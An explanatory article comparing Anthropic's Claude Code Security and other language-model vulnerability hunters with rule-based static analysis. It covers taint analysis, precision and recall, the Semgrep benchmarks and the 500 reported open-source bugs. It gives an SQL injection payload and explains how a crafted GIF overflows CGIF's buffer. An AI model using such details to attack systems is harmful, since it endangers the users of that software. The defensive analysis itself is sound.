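# Claude Code Security compared with conventional static application security testing

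## How conventional static analysis finds vulnerabilities

On 20 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that uses a language model to read a codebase, report vulnerabilities and propose patches. Commentators immediately compared it with static application security testing (SAST), the rule-based scanning that many companies already ran on their code, and asked how much of SAST it would replace.

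Static application security testing (SAST) automatically searches source code for vulnerabilities without running the program. A SAST tool comes with a library of rules, each describing a dangerous code pattern or data flow, and reports every place in the code that matches a rule. Companies usually scan during development, because flaws cost far less to fix then than after release.

The rules in static analysis tools vary a good deal in what they can express. The oldest scanners, such as FlawFinder and RATS, mainly matched syntax, according to the short history in *Memoir* (2026), a paper on false alarms; FindBugs then brought data-flow analysis to Java, and current products such as CodeQL, Semgrep, Checkmarx and Fortify follow data from one function into the next. The rules in these newer tools often match a route that data takes through a program, which a text search could not find. Much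 of the commentary passed over this difference. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), described static analysis as a method that "matches code against known vulnerability patterns", and *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, referred to "comparing code with known vulnerability signatures". Both descriptions fit the oldest scanners. Anthropic's isn't wrong about the newer tools either, because they still depend on rules that somebody wrote beforehand.

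### Following a request into a database

Take an invented web application for a firm that bills its customers. One page lets a logged-in user search for a customer by name:

```python
@app.get("/customers")
@login_required
def find_customers():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

SQL injection can occur when a function inserts a parameter from a web request directly into an SQL database query. If the query looks up customers by name, an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. This makes the query's condition true for every row, so the page returns the whole customer table.

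A scan starts by parsing the code into an abstract syntax tree, in which every function, assignment and expression is a node with its parts beneath it, so spacing and line breaks no longer matter. Simple rules work directly on this tree. A rule might flag any call to `db.execute` whose argument joins a string to something else. That rule would miss the flaw above, because the joining happens a line before the call. It would also flag a harmless query that a programmer had split into two fixed strings to keep the lines short.

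To do better, the tool has to build a call graph, which records which functions call which, and a data-flow graph, whose nodes are the parts of the code that carry values when the program runs. *About data flow analysis*, in GitHub's documentation for its CodeQL engine, uses the expression `x || y` ("x or y") as an example. Edges lead from `x` and `y` to the whole expression, because either may supply the result. An `if` statement appears in the syntax tree but not in the data-flow graph, because it carries no value.

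Taint analysis uses these graphs to trace untrusted input from where it enters a program (the source) to where it can do harm (the sink). It also tracks values derived from that input, whereas ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. If `x` is untrusted and the program computes `y = x + 1`, taint analysis treats `y` as untrusted too. The customer search requires this because `query` is a new string that contains `name`.

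A taint rule for the Semgrep scanner must define sources and sinks, and can also define sanitisers and propagators. Sanitisers are functions that make data safe, so the engine stops treating their output as tainted. Propagators describe how taint moves through library functions that the engine doesn't already model, such as C's `strcpy`, which copies its second argument into its first. For the customer search, a rule would name `request.args` as a source and the query text given to `db.execute` as a sink. The engine marks `name` as tainted, then `query`, finds that `query` reaches the sink without passing through a sanitiser, and reports the line and the path to it. The usual fix is to pass the name separately, as in `db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", [name])`, so that the database never reads it as part of the command. The finding then disappears, provided that the rule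 defines only the query text as the sink.

In real programs, this path can run through several files. The name may enter in one, go through a helper in another and reach the database in a third. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark from the scanner vendor Snyk, covers twenty open-source web applications with 108 vulnerabilities, 62 of which involve data flow across more than one file. Tracing these flows takes a lot of computation. GitHub's documentation separates local analysis, which stays inside one function, from global analysis, which covers the entire program. It lists several things that make the global data-flow graph hard to compute: library functions whose source code is missing, calls whose target is known only at run time, and multiple pointers to the same value, where a write through one changes what is read through the others.

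Semgrep's editions differ in how far they follow data through a program. The free Community Edition analyses one function at a time, and Semgrep warns on the download page that it "will miss many true positives" in security work. The commercial engine follows data across functions by default and across files if the customer switches that on. Even then, according to Semgrep's notes on cross-file analysis, a scan falls back to analysing single files if it needs more than 5 GB of memory in preparation or runs past three hours, and scans of a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) do not use cross-file analysis. Two teams that use Semgrep may therefore be getting scans of very different depth, so a comparison that names a scanner without its edition or settings can leave unclear how thoroughly the code was analysed.

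Tracing a complete path does not show whether the defences along it work. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a web application that receives an address, checks it against a list of permitted addresses, decodes it and then redirects the visitor to it. The analyser can detect the check, but the check runs before decoding, and the decoded address may lead somewhere else. OpenAI cites a real 2024 case in Express, a widely used web framework, where malformed addresses bypassed common checks of this kind. OpenAI was explaining the design of its own rival product, so it had a reason to emphasise this weakness. The weakness is still real, because a rule that accepts a sanitiser by name cannot test whether it suits the place where the data ends up.

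### The invoice that belongs to somebody else

A different page of the same invented application shows a customer an invoice:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get(number)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

If an application checks only that a user is logged in, a customer reading invoice 1041 can change the number in the address bar to 1042 and read another customer's bill. This is broken access control, a missing or faulty check on who may see or do something. It is closely related to the business logic flaw, in which code runs as written but permits something the application should forbid.

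Data flows here from the web address into a database lookup, but it flows the same way on a correct page. The database library handles the number safely, so no dangerous command results. The flaw is that no line compares the invoice's owner with the user, and this is a flaw only because of how this firm does business. In an application where colleagues share all invoices, the same function would need no change. Nothing in the code shows which of the two situations applies.

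*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) argues that people can write an injection rule before an application exists, whereas an ownership rule has to come from the application itself. Duarte and colleagues ran CodeQL and Semgrep, with the tools' ready-made security rules, on vulnerable versions of 25 open-source projects containing 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws. Neither tool found any of the 30. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, but only 66 involved the right file or route. The paper also presents a detector of its own. Duarte and colleagues wrote no project-specific rules for the two scanners, so the result shows how the standard rule packs perform and leaves open what a tailored rule could do.

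Generic rules for this kind of flaw exist, but they are limited. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* documents a CodeQL query for C# web applications that looks for methods which accept an identifier and contain no authorisation check; GitHub rates its precision as medium. Semgrep publishes a rule for a similar flaw in the same family of applications and gives it the severity level "INFO". Such rules recognise the check that a framework normally provides, and they give wrong results when a project has built its own. In *False positive*, a report on CodeQL's public issue tracker, the C# developer alensiljak (2024) described dozens of false alarms in a project that checked permissions through a custom attribute. The reply said that it was hard to see how any general rule could recognise the attribute, and that unless somebody could suggest one, the developer would have to dismiss the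 alarms by hand.

A custom rule avoids this problem because its author can include the missing policy. For the invented application, the rule might flag every page function that calls `Invoice.query.get` and returns without comparing `invoice.customer_id` with `current_user.customer_id`. Semgrep offers a recipe, with an estimated writing time of 15 minutes, that finds pages lacking a project's compulsory login decorator and can block them before they ship. It would miss the invoice page, which has the decorator, so a rule for that flaw has to check ownership. The blog post *Fine-tuning Semgrep for Ruby Security* (s0rcy, 2024) comes closer, with a rule that checks that a call to Pundit, a popular authorisation library, follows each sensitive operation. Researchers have tried to spare developers the work of writing such rules. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero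 Trust Principle* (2025) describes two analysers, BolaRay and MOCGuard, that infer ownership from the relations between database tables, using a small set of hand-written authorisation models.

The custom rule works only as well as its author knows the codebase. It raises a false alarm if a colleague puts the ownership test in a helper function, and it reports nothing if another loads invoices through a different database call. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways applications establish authority over an object into five types: comparing owners, restricting the query to the caller's own records, calling a permission library, checking a parent object, and demanding a role. Each type looks different in every language and framework.

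They also found a case that would get past most rules that only look for the presence of a check. In a popular business-intelligence platform, the code that deletes an access token first calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete it. The call uses the right library, action and object type, but it lists the requesting user as the token's owner instead of the true owner. The check therefore passes for every user, and the next step deletes whatever token the request named.

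Dynamic application security testing (DAST), which tests a running application from outside by sending it requests, can also catch the invoice flaw. A tester logs in as one customer, requests another's invoice and checks the response. *AuthProbe* (2026) automates this under several identities and needs no source code, though any such test covers only the pages its requests reach. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. It suits crashes and memory errors, but would probably miss a page that displays the wrong bill without an error. Software composition analysis (SCA) checks third-party components for known vulnerabilities. It could warn the firm about an outdated web framework, but would miss both flaws above because they are in the firm's own code.

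### Precision, recall and the cost of a false alarm

A scanner's performance can be measured by precision, the share of its findings that are real vulnerabilities, and recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that it reports. Suppose an application contains 20 vulnerabilities, and a scanner reports 50 findings, of which 10 are real. Its precision is 10/50, or 20%, and its recall is 10/20, or 50%. The other 40 findings are false positives, and 10 real vulnerabilities go unreported. If the rules are then loosened so that the scanner finds 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities but reports 150 findings, recall rises to 75% and precision drops to 10%.

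People use the terms for a tool's accuracy inconsistently. Some vendors call precision the "true positive rate", which in statistics means recall. "False positive rate" properly means the share of harmless cases that a tool flags, as *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines it, but people in the industry often use it for the share of reports that are false. Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in a real application. Perhaps for that reason, researchers seldom measure precision or recall. The same survey, which covers 246 static analysers, counted 43 papers that reported precision and 39 that reported recall, against 182 that showed a tool could detect vulnerabilities and gave at most a count.

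*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on AI-written code samples that people had also checked by hand. CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34, while Semgrep had 0.52 and 0.54. Since 39% of the samples were vulnerable, flagging every sample would have given a precision of 0.39 with perfect recall, so Semgrep's precision was only modestly better than that of no analysis. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compared scanners on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired pieces of C and C++ code and found that the number of alerts separated the two groups about as well as chance. Newer releases of CodeQL caught more vulnerabilities, but their false alarms rose almost as much. This is a hard test, since vulnerable code and its repaired version may differ by a single line, but the results suggest that higher recall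 alone doesn't necessarily mean better analysis.

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) examined the sources of CodeQL's false alarms. The researchers ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability, and selected the ten noisiest queries. Those ten produced 19,456 alerts that the study counted as false, or about 117 per project version, and found 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they could have found. These figures make CodeQL look worse than it is overall, because the study selected the noisiest queries and its initial automatic sorting counted an alert as false if it did not lead to the known vulnerability. The 500 cases that the researchers then read by hand are more informative.

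In over a third of these false alarms, the code contained a check or some other constraint that CodeQL had failed to recognise. In OpenAI's redirect example, by contrast, a check was present but did not work. An engine that cannot judge whether a defence works will both miss vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. Many of the remaining alarms were false for reasons outside the code path. In the data platform Apache Kylin, CodeQL correctly reported that a value from a web request helps determine a file's location, but only administrators can send that request. In Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from documents, it flagged an SQL command assembled from strings, in a tool that developers run offline to evaluate the software. As in the invoice example, whether either deserves a warning depends on whom the project's owners trust.

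Someone has to review each of these alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 328 of 433 sampled alarms from the in-house analyser at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, were false. Each inspection took about 10 minutes, and any alarm that looked false went to a second reviewer. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take about 55 to 109 hours to review. The alarms concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds accesses and divisions by zero, so the time per alarm may differ for web vulnerabilities. Tencent accepts this burden because it would rather check many false alarms than miss a real bug.

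Most developers will adopt a tool only if fewer than 15 to 20% of its alerts are false, according to earlier research that Sajadi and colleagues cite. False alarms waste hours, but the greater harm may be that people who have dismissed thirty in a row are unlikely to read the next alert carefully, even though it may be real. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with practitioners at which the most experienced survey respondent said that the motivation to start on a thousand findings is often missing. Participants valued being able to follow the path of unsafe data step by step, which a taint analyser can show but a bare pattern match cannot.

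Companies tolerate the noise partly because SAST is deterministic by design, so the same input always gives the same output. A team can let a rule block a release knowing that a repeat scan of the same code will give the same result, and an auditor can read the rule. Repeatable results can still be wrong. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 66 faults in six SAST tools, 32 of which the tools' developers have confirmed or fixed. One Rust analyser kept warning about a memory error after a repair had removed it. Failures can also pass unnoticed. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* examined a set of cases chosen because performance had dropped. In those cases, 79% of the Semgrep scans contained messages about code the parser could not handle or analysis that timed out, yet all of those scans had reported success.

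## Language models tried as code scanners in 2025

Researchers had been looking for vulnerabilities with language models for more than a year before Anthropic released Claude Code Security. Their early finds were mostly memory errors in C programs. These errors suit agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as file search and a debugger, because an agent can test a suspected error by running the program to see whether it crashes.

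Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2024), announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed. The agent read the surrounding code and tried a test, which failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. It then wrote a different query, which crashed the program by triggering a slightly different bug from the one it had set out to find. SQLite uses the column number −1 for a row's internal identifier, and one function calculated an array position from that number, so it wrote to memory before the start of the array.

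The team then fuzzed SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug again. The researchers still thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent. In July 2025 Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep, using threat intelligence, had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use.

OpenAI announced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model describing the project's design and what it needs to protect. It checks each new change against that model, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported 92% recall on repositories with known and deliberately planted flaws but gave no figure for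 precision, so prospective users could not tell what share of Aardvark's findings were false alarms.

### Eleven web applications

Flaws in web applications are a harder test because they rarely cause crashes. The most detailed trial before the launch was probably Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). Semgrep ran two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling over 800,000 lines of code. It chose real, actively maintained projects because practice applications often have comments and file names that give the flaws away, and models have probably read the published solutions.

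The researchers ran each agent once per application for each of six types of flaw. They then reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running applications. Claude Code reported 330 findings, of which 46 (14%) were real, and Codex reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real. These percentages measure precision, although Semgrep calls them "true positive rates".

| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Precision | Codex: real / reported | Precision |
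|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure direct object reference (one customer can open another's invoice) | 13 / 59 | 22% | 0 / 5 | 0% |
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 | 10% | 5 / 37 | 14% |
| Path traversal (a request reaches files outside the intended folder) | 5 / 36 | 14% | 8 / 17 | 47% |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 5% | 0 / 5 | 0% |
| Server-side request forgery (an attacker chooses an address that the server contacts) | 8 / 65 | 12% | 8 / 23 | 35% |
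| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 12 / 74 | 16% | 0 / 28 | 0% |

Semgrep concluded that the agents handle context well but lose track of data flows. Claude Code's results fit this, as it did best on flaws like the invoice one, which depend on context, and worst on SQL injection, which depends on following data. The agents often missed that the server had already made the data safe, and they struggled to trace data from server code into browser code.

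The rest of the table fits less well. Claude Code did worse on authentication bypass than on cross-site scripting, and Codex found no invoice-type flaws but was right about nearly half of the path traversals it reported. Claude Code's 22% on invoice-type flaws also depends heavily on one application, where all ten of its reports were real. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 were real, or about 6%, barely better than its result on SQL injection.

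The prompt was short and rather leading. It stated that somebody had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and instructed the agent to find and fix them all. A model given this prompt is likely to report something whether or not the flaws exist, so a more careful prompt might well have produced fewer false alarms. Semgrep later described the results as a lower bound.

Semgrep also sells a scanner, and it has offered a private beta of its own AI-based detection for these access-control flaws. It didn't report recall, and it published no results from a conventional scanner on the same 11 applications, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules would have done better. Still, standard rules found nothing in Duarte and colleagues' test of access-control flaws, so an ordinary scan might well have missed Claude Code's 13 real findings.

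The main Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability. Reviewing Claude Code's 284 false alarms would cost far more, because it would take a person about 47 hours at Tencent's figure of ten minutes per alarm. Some of the false alarms were harmless advice, such as passing values separately in an SQL query that was already safe. Others came with fixes that broke working code, for instance by escaping the same HTML twice.

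### Checks in another file

Two months later, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) looked at why so many of the access-control findings were wrong. Semgrep sorted Claude Code's 59 reports by where the application checked permissions. Eleven of the 16 reports were real where there was no check, as were 3 of the 6 where everything relevant was in one function or file. (These add up to 14, one more than the total Semgrep gives.) None of the 19 reports was real where the check was spread over several files, and neither were any of the 18 where the web framework applied it automatically.

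About four-fifths of the false alarms concerned code whose check was somewhere else. In one example, a page function fetched a project by its number without visibly checking who was asking, but the function it called did check, using an ownership rule defined in a third place. Helper functions can mislead a custom rule in the same way. An agent can open the other file, but in these cases Claude Code based its conclusion on too little of the code.

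It did well when the evidence was close together. In the event-management software Indico, it found a function that receives the logged-in user as `user`, then replaces that value with the requested account. The next line calls `user.can_be_modified(user)`, which therefore checks whether the requested account may modify itself. This check always passes, so any user could read anyone's account details. Semgrep reported the flaw to the maintainers, and it became CVE-2025-59034 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Semgrep, a scanner's standard rules would usually miss this flaw, although a team could write a rule for it.

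A newer model did not solve the problem. Semgrep also tried Codex with GPT-5-Codex, and only 2 of its 44 access-control reports were real.

### Three runs, three answers

Semgrep repeated the access-control search three times on each of three applications, using the same prompt and code each time. On one application, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. In the main experiment, all ten of Claude Code's reports on this application were real. If the run with three findings had replaced those ten reports, Claude Code's precision on this type of flaw would have been at most 6 of 52, or 12%, instead of 22%.

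Semgrep blamed the way agents handle large codebases. An agent that has read more than fits in its context window has to summarise, and the summary may omit an important function name or file path. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on code from the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He gave the model no tools and put the code directly in the prompt, so it didn't need to search or summarise. In 100 runs on code with a flaw he already knew about, o3 found the flaw 8 times and concluded 66 times that there was no bug. It also found a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-37899.

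If each run has an independent 8% chance of finding a flaw, it takes nine runs to have a better than even chance of finding it, and 36 to reach 95%. Repeating a scan helps, but each run adds to the cost and produces more false alarms to review. Inconsistent results also cause duplicate tickets, because the software that companies use to track vulnerabilities often treats a finding as fixed once it no longer appears in a scan. If the model only overlooked the flaw, the next scan may open a second ticket for it.

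### A benchmark of very small programs

In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) tested both conventional scanners and language models. They prepared ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, passwords written into the code and outdated dependencies. They ran three static analysers, SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code, with default settings. They also sent each whole project in a single prompt to GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

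They compared the tools mainly by F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The models averaged between 0.75 and 0.80, and the analysers between 0.26 and 0.55. Adding up the counts for all ten projects shows where the difference comes from:

| Tool | Real / reported | Precision, all projects together | Precision, as published | Recall, all projects together |
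|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 / 15 | 87% | 57% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 21 / 26 | 81% | 63% | 33% |
| Snyk Code | 42 / 57 | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 / 74 | 74% | 76% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 48 / 61 | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 / 70 | 74% | 72% | 83% |

The published precision is averaged over projects, counting as zero any project where the tool reported nothing. SonarQube reported nothing in four of the ten projects, which lowered its average to 57% even though 13 of its 15 findings were correct. The models' real advantage was in recall, though even that may be somewhat inflated, because finding outdated dependencies is normally a job for software composition analysis.

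The scoring was also lenient about location. The models always named the right file but never the right place within it, and Gnieciak and Szandala did not count this against them. Some of the models' false alarms would be odd coming from a conventional tool. Mistral Large, for example, warned that a database library was out of date when the project used the latest version.

GPT-4.1's precision here was 74%, against 14% for Claude Code in Semgrep's experiment. The models differ, but program size probably explains most of the gap. All ten C# projects together come to about 42,000 characters, with a vulnerability about every 670 characters, so a model that flags something suspicious in code like that will usually be right. Semgrep's largest application had 250,000 lines. The C# projects also included the kind of injection flaws that Claude Code struggled with, which suggests that models can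 recognise injection when the source and the sink are close together. The distance between source and sink seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of flaw.

### Anthropic's first security command

Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, published on 6 August 2025, introduced a Claude Code command called /security-review and a companion tool that runs the same check automatically on each new pull request on GitHub. When a developer types the command, Claude checks the changes on the current branch, the developer's separate line of work, for security problems before they join the main code.

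The command is essentially a long prompt that tells Claude to ignore problems that existed before the change, report only flaws it is more than 80% confident an attacker could exploit, and recheck each finding and drop the doubtful ones. Tanner (2026), in *Claude Code Security Evolution*, calls this a single pass over a branch's changes, in contrast to the later product's deeper analysis of a whole codebase. Tanner writes for StackHawk, which sells tests of running applications.

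Anthropic reported that the GitHub tool had caught two serious flaws in the company's own code before release. One would have let an attacker run commands through an internal tool, and the other was a server-side request forgery in a system for managing credentials. When Semgrep tried the command on three of its applications, the command found only one cross-site scripting flaw. However, Semgrep ran it on entire codebases, while Anthropic had designed it to review code changes. In its user guide, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, Anthropic tells customers to use the reviews alongside their existing security practices and manual code review.

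People in the industry disagreed about what the command meant for SAST. Tanner quotes two of them from *Dark Reading*'s coverage that August. Pieter Danhieux, who runs the training company Secure Code Warrior, said that everyone had expected static testing tools to disappear eventually, but that it was happening faster than he had thought. Danny Allan of Snyk, which sells such a tool, worried that companies would rely on a nondeterministic check where they need a deterministic one.

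By the end of the year, practitioners who had tested both static analysers and language models tended to want both. At the Black Hat Europe conference, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova (2025) presented *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, which covers 33 logic flaws in small Python web applications. Static analysers had found none of them with their built-in rules. In one, a shop checks a customer's discount codes and lists the valid ones without duplicates, but then applies discounts from the original list, so a customer who enters the same 50% code twice gets the discount twice. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova thought that language models could often follow flaws like this, but found them expensive on large codebases, sensitive to wording and inconsistent from run to run.

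DeLancey (2025) gave developers much the same advice in *Evaluating AI Vulnerability Detection*, an article that Semgrep sponsored. They could expect a model to find real flaws in access control and business logic, but should use static analysis for injection flaws and be prepared for a second scan to give different results. Semgrep's 2026 product combines the two methods. Rules narrow the search, and a model judges whether a permission check covers the right object.

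## The 500 open-source vulnerabilities and the reports of speed

When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, it cited research it had published two weeks earlier. On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company reported in *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. A 0-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. The researchers tested the model, not Claude Code Security, so the result applies to the product only as far as the product works the same way.

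The researchers placed Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with the latest versions of open-source projects. The model had ordinary utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no custom software to steer the search. Google's Project Zero had given Big Sleep more guidance by pointing it to a recent change to SQLite.

They concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program typically writes to memory it shouldn't touch. Many such errors, like Big Sleep's SQLite bug, crash the program, and tools called address sanitisers catch many of the others. Claude reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and re-ranked the rest, since many crashes are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's researchers then validated the first round and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of bugs grew. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model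 is a pro at finding security flaws*, either Anthropic's researchers or the outside researchers had validated each of the 500.

After this much checking, most of the 500 bugs are probably real. But Carlini and colleagues did not publish how many candidates they discarded during filtering. Readers cannot calculate the model's precision or recall from their account.

### Looking for the same mistake twice

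The researchers described three of the bugs. The first was in GhostScript, a widely used program for processing PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing the program and then reading its code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's commit history, the record of past changes, and found a change that fixed a security problem. After working out what the fix did, it checked other places that called the same function for the same problem, and built a file that crashed GhostScript. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) identifies the bug as a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory before the start of a buffer, a block of memory set aside for data.

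Some readers misunderstood this. In the journalist Dan Goodin's Mastodon thread *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, one user accused Anthropic of taking credit for the flaw that the maintainers had already fixed. Another replied that Claude had used the old fix to find a second flaw.

Searching for variants of a fixed bug is an old technique, and rule-based tools do it well. In Goodin's thread, David Chisnall gave the example of Coccinelle, a tool that matches and rewrites patterns in code. A programmer describes the code as it stood before a fix, and the tool finds similar code elsewhere. Chisnall added that few projects use Coccinelle, and that doing the same work by hand is so expensive that almost nobody does it.

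So a static analyser could probably have found the GhostScript bug if somebody had read the old fix, suspected that it might apply elsewhere and written a rule. Claude did that work unprompted, which could save a lot of labour.

### Four lines that may or may not be safe

The second bug was in OpenSC, a utility for working with smart cards. Fuzzing and general reading failed here too, so Claude searched for calls to functions that often cause trouble. It found several calls in a row to `strcat`, a C function that appends one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits. Whether such code is dangerous depends on the lengths, as in this invented example:

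```c
char path[32];
strcpy(path, folder);
strcat(path, "/");
strcat(path, filename);
```

If `folder` has 20 characters and `filename` has 15, the result takes up 37 bytes, including the slash and the zero byte that ends every C string. The buffer holds 32, so the last five bytes overwrite whatever follows it in memory. If code elsewhere guarantees that the two names never total more than 30 characters, the same four lines are safe.

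A simple rule flags every call to `strcat`, safe or not, whereas Claude concluded that the code in OpenSC could overflow its buffer. Carlini and colleagues report that existing fuzzers had rarely run the relevant line because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold.

This is the weakest of the three examples. In a Hacker News thread that lebovic (2026) started about *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*, one user dismissed the example as "Grepping for strcat()", meaning a plain text search. A participant in Goodin's thread who had analysed what appears to be the same code thought it was not exploitable.

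The fix doesn't settle the dispute. The pull request that replaced the calls described `strcat` as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz (2026) quoted this remark on the oss-security mailing list and guessed that the maintainers saw the change as pointless and made it only to stop the reports. The remark also suggests that conventional scanners were already flagging this code, or code like it. If so, Claude's contribution was its judgement about the length, which is what people disputed.

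Even a real overflow in OpenSC can be of little use to an attacker. Carlini found another one, which the security firm VulnCheck rates as low severity in *OpenSC < 0.27.0-rc1 Stack Buffer Overflow*. To exploit it, an attacker has to be physically present with a specially made smart card or USB device. Nothing links that bug to the 500, but it shows how much severity depends on how people use a program.

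### When compression makes the data longer

CGIF, the library with the third bug, writes GIF images. The GIF format compresses pixels with an algorithm called LZW, which builds a dictionary of pixel sequences as it goes:

1. The dictionary starts with a code for each colour.
2. The encoder finds the longest sequence in the dictionary that matches the next pixels, and writes its code.
3. It adds that sequence plus the following pixel to the dictionary, so that longer sequences gradually get codes of their own.
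4. When the dictionary is full, at 4,096 codes, the encoder writes a special "clear" code and starts a new dictionary.

Each code from step 2 covers at least one pixel, so an image of *n* pixels needs at most *n* of them. CGIF set aside room for *n* + 2 codes, which covered those, a clear code at the start and a code to mark the end. It left no room for the clear codes in step 4. If the encoder resets its dictionary *N* times, the worst case is *n* + *N* + 2 codes, as Anthropic explains in its report on the bug, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026).

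Normally this does no harm, because repeated sequences save far more codes than the resets add. An attacker needs an image with almost no repetition, such as 10,000 pixels in 256 colours, arranged so that no pair of neighbouring pixels occurs twice. Every code then covers a single pixel, and the dictionary fills up after about 3,840 codes, so the encoder resets it twice. The encoder writes 10,000 codes for the pixels and two for the resets, plus one code at the start and one at the end, for a total of 10,004. The buffer has room for only 10,002, so the last two overwrite other memory.

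Random input is unlikely to do this. In a 256-colour image of pure noise, roughly 110 pairs would repeat by chance before the dictionary filled up. Each repeat would save one code, and a reset adds only one, so the result would fit easily. Carlini and colleagues point out that a fuzzer could run every line and every branch of CGIF and still miss the bug, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it.

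This bug would also be hard to catch with a SAST rule. The code uses no function as notorious as `strcat`, and the programmer did calculate a buffer size. To detect that the size is wrong, an analyser would have to determine how often the encoder can reset its dictionary. An analyser that warns about every write it cannot prove safe might have flagged the line, though probably among many harmless ones. This bug is the best evidence of the three that a model can find flaws that rules miss, because the programmer misunderstood how the algorithm behaves.

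However, Anthropic's accounts of the bug conflict. In February, Carlini and colleagues credited Opus 4.6 with finding it and were especially impressed that the model had proved the flaw with a working demonstration. In a report published in July, Anthropic credits Claude Mythos Preview instead and describes the bug as "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning that nobody had triggered it by running the program. Anthropic dates the discovery to 18 December 2025 and the fix to 19 January 2026, but it created the report only at the end of March. Perhaps the report contains standard wording that doesn't fit this case. CGIF's maintainer did accept that the code needed fixing.

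### The comparison nobody ran

Carlini and colleagues compared Claude only with fuzzers. They did not report running CodeQL, Semgrep or any other static analyser on the same code, so it is unknown how many of the 500 bugs a conventional scanner would have found. One user in Goodin's thread thought existing scanners should have caught the published bugs, especially the `strcat` calls.

In *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the research amazing. A reader replied that he would be amazed when an AI tool beat standard SAST tools on a curated benchmark instead of in its vendor's press release. That demand is fair, though a good test would also have to count false alarms.

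Another of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, argued that a language model can find new instances of known classes of vulnerability but never a new class, and that a database and some rules could do the same. Each of the three published bugs belongs to a known class, but existing rules can still miss such bugs, as they probably did with the one in CGIF.

The kind of bug matters more for the comparison with SAST. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named business logic flaws and broken access control as examples of what rule-based tools often miss, then cited the 500 vulnerabilities as proof of Claude's progress. But those vulnerabilities came from a search for memory corruption. A model that finds a missing clear code in an image encoder may well be good at noticing that a page shows one customer's invoice to another, but the February research didn't test this. Semgrep had tested an earlier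 model on access control, and most of the flaws Claude Code reported were false positives.

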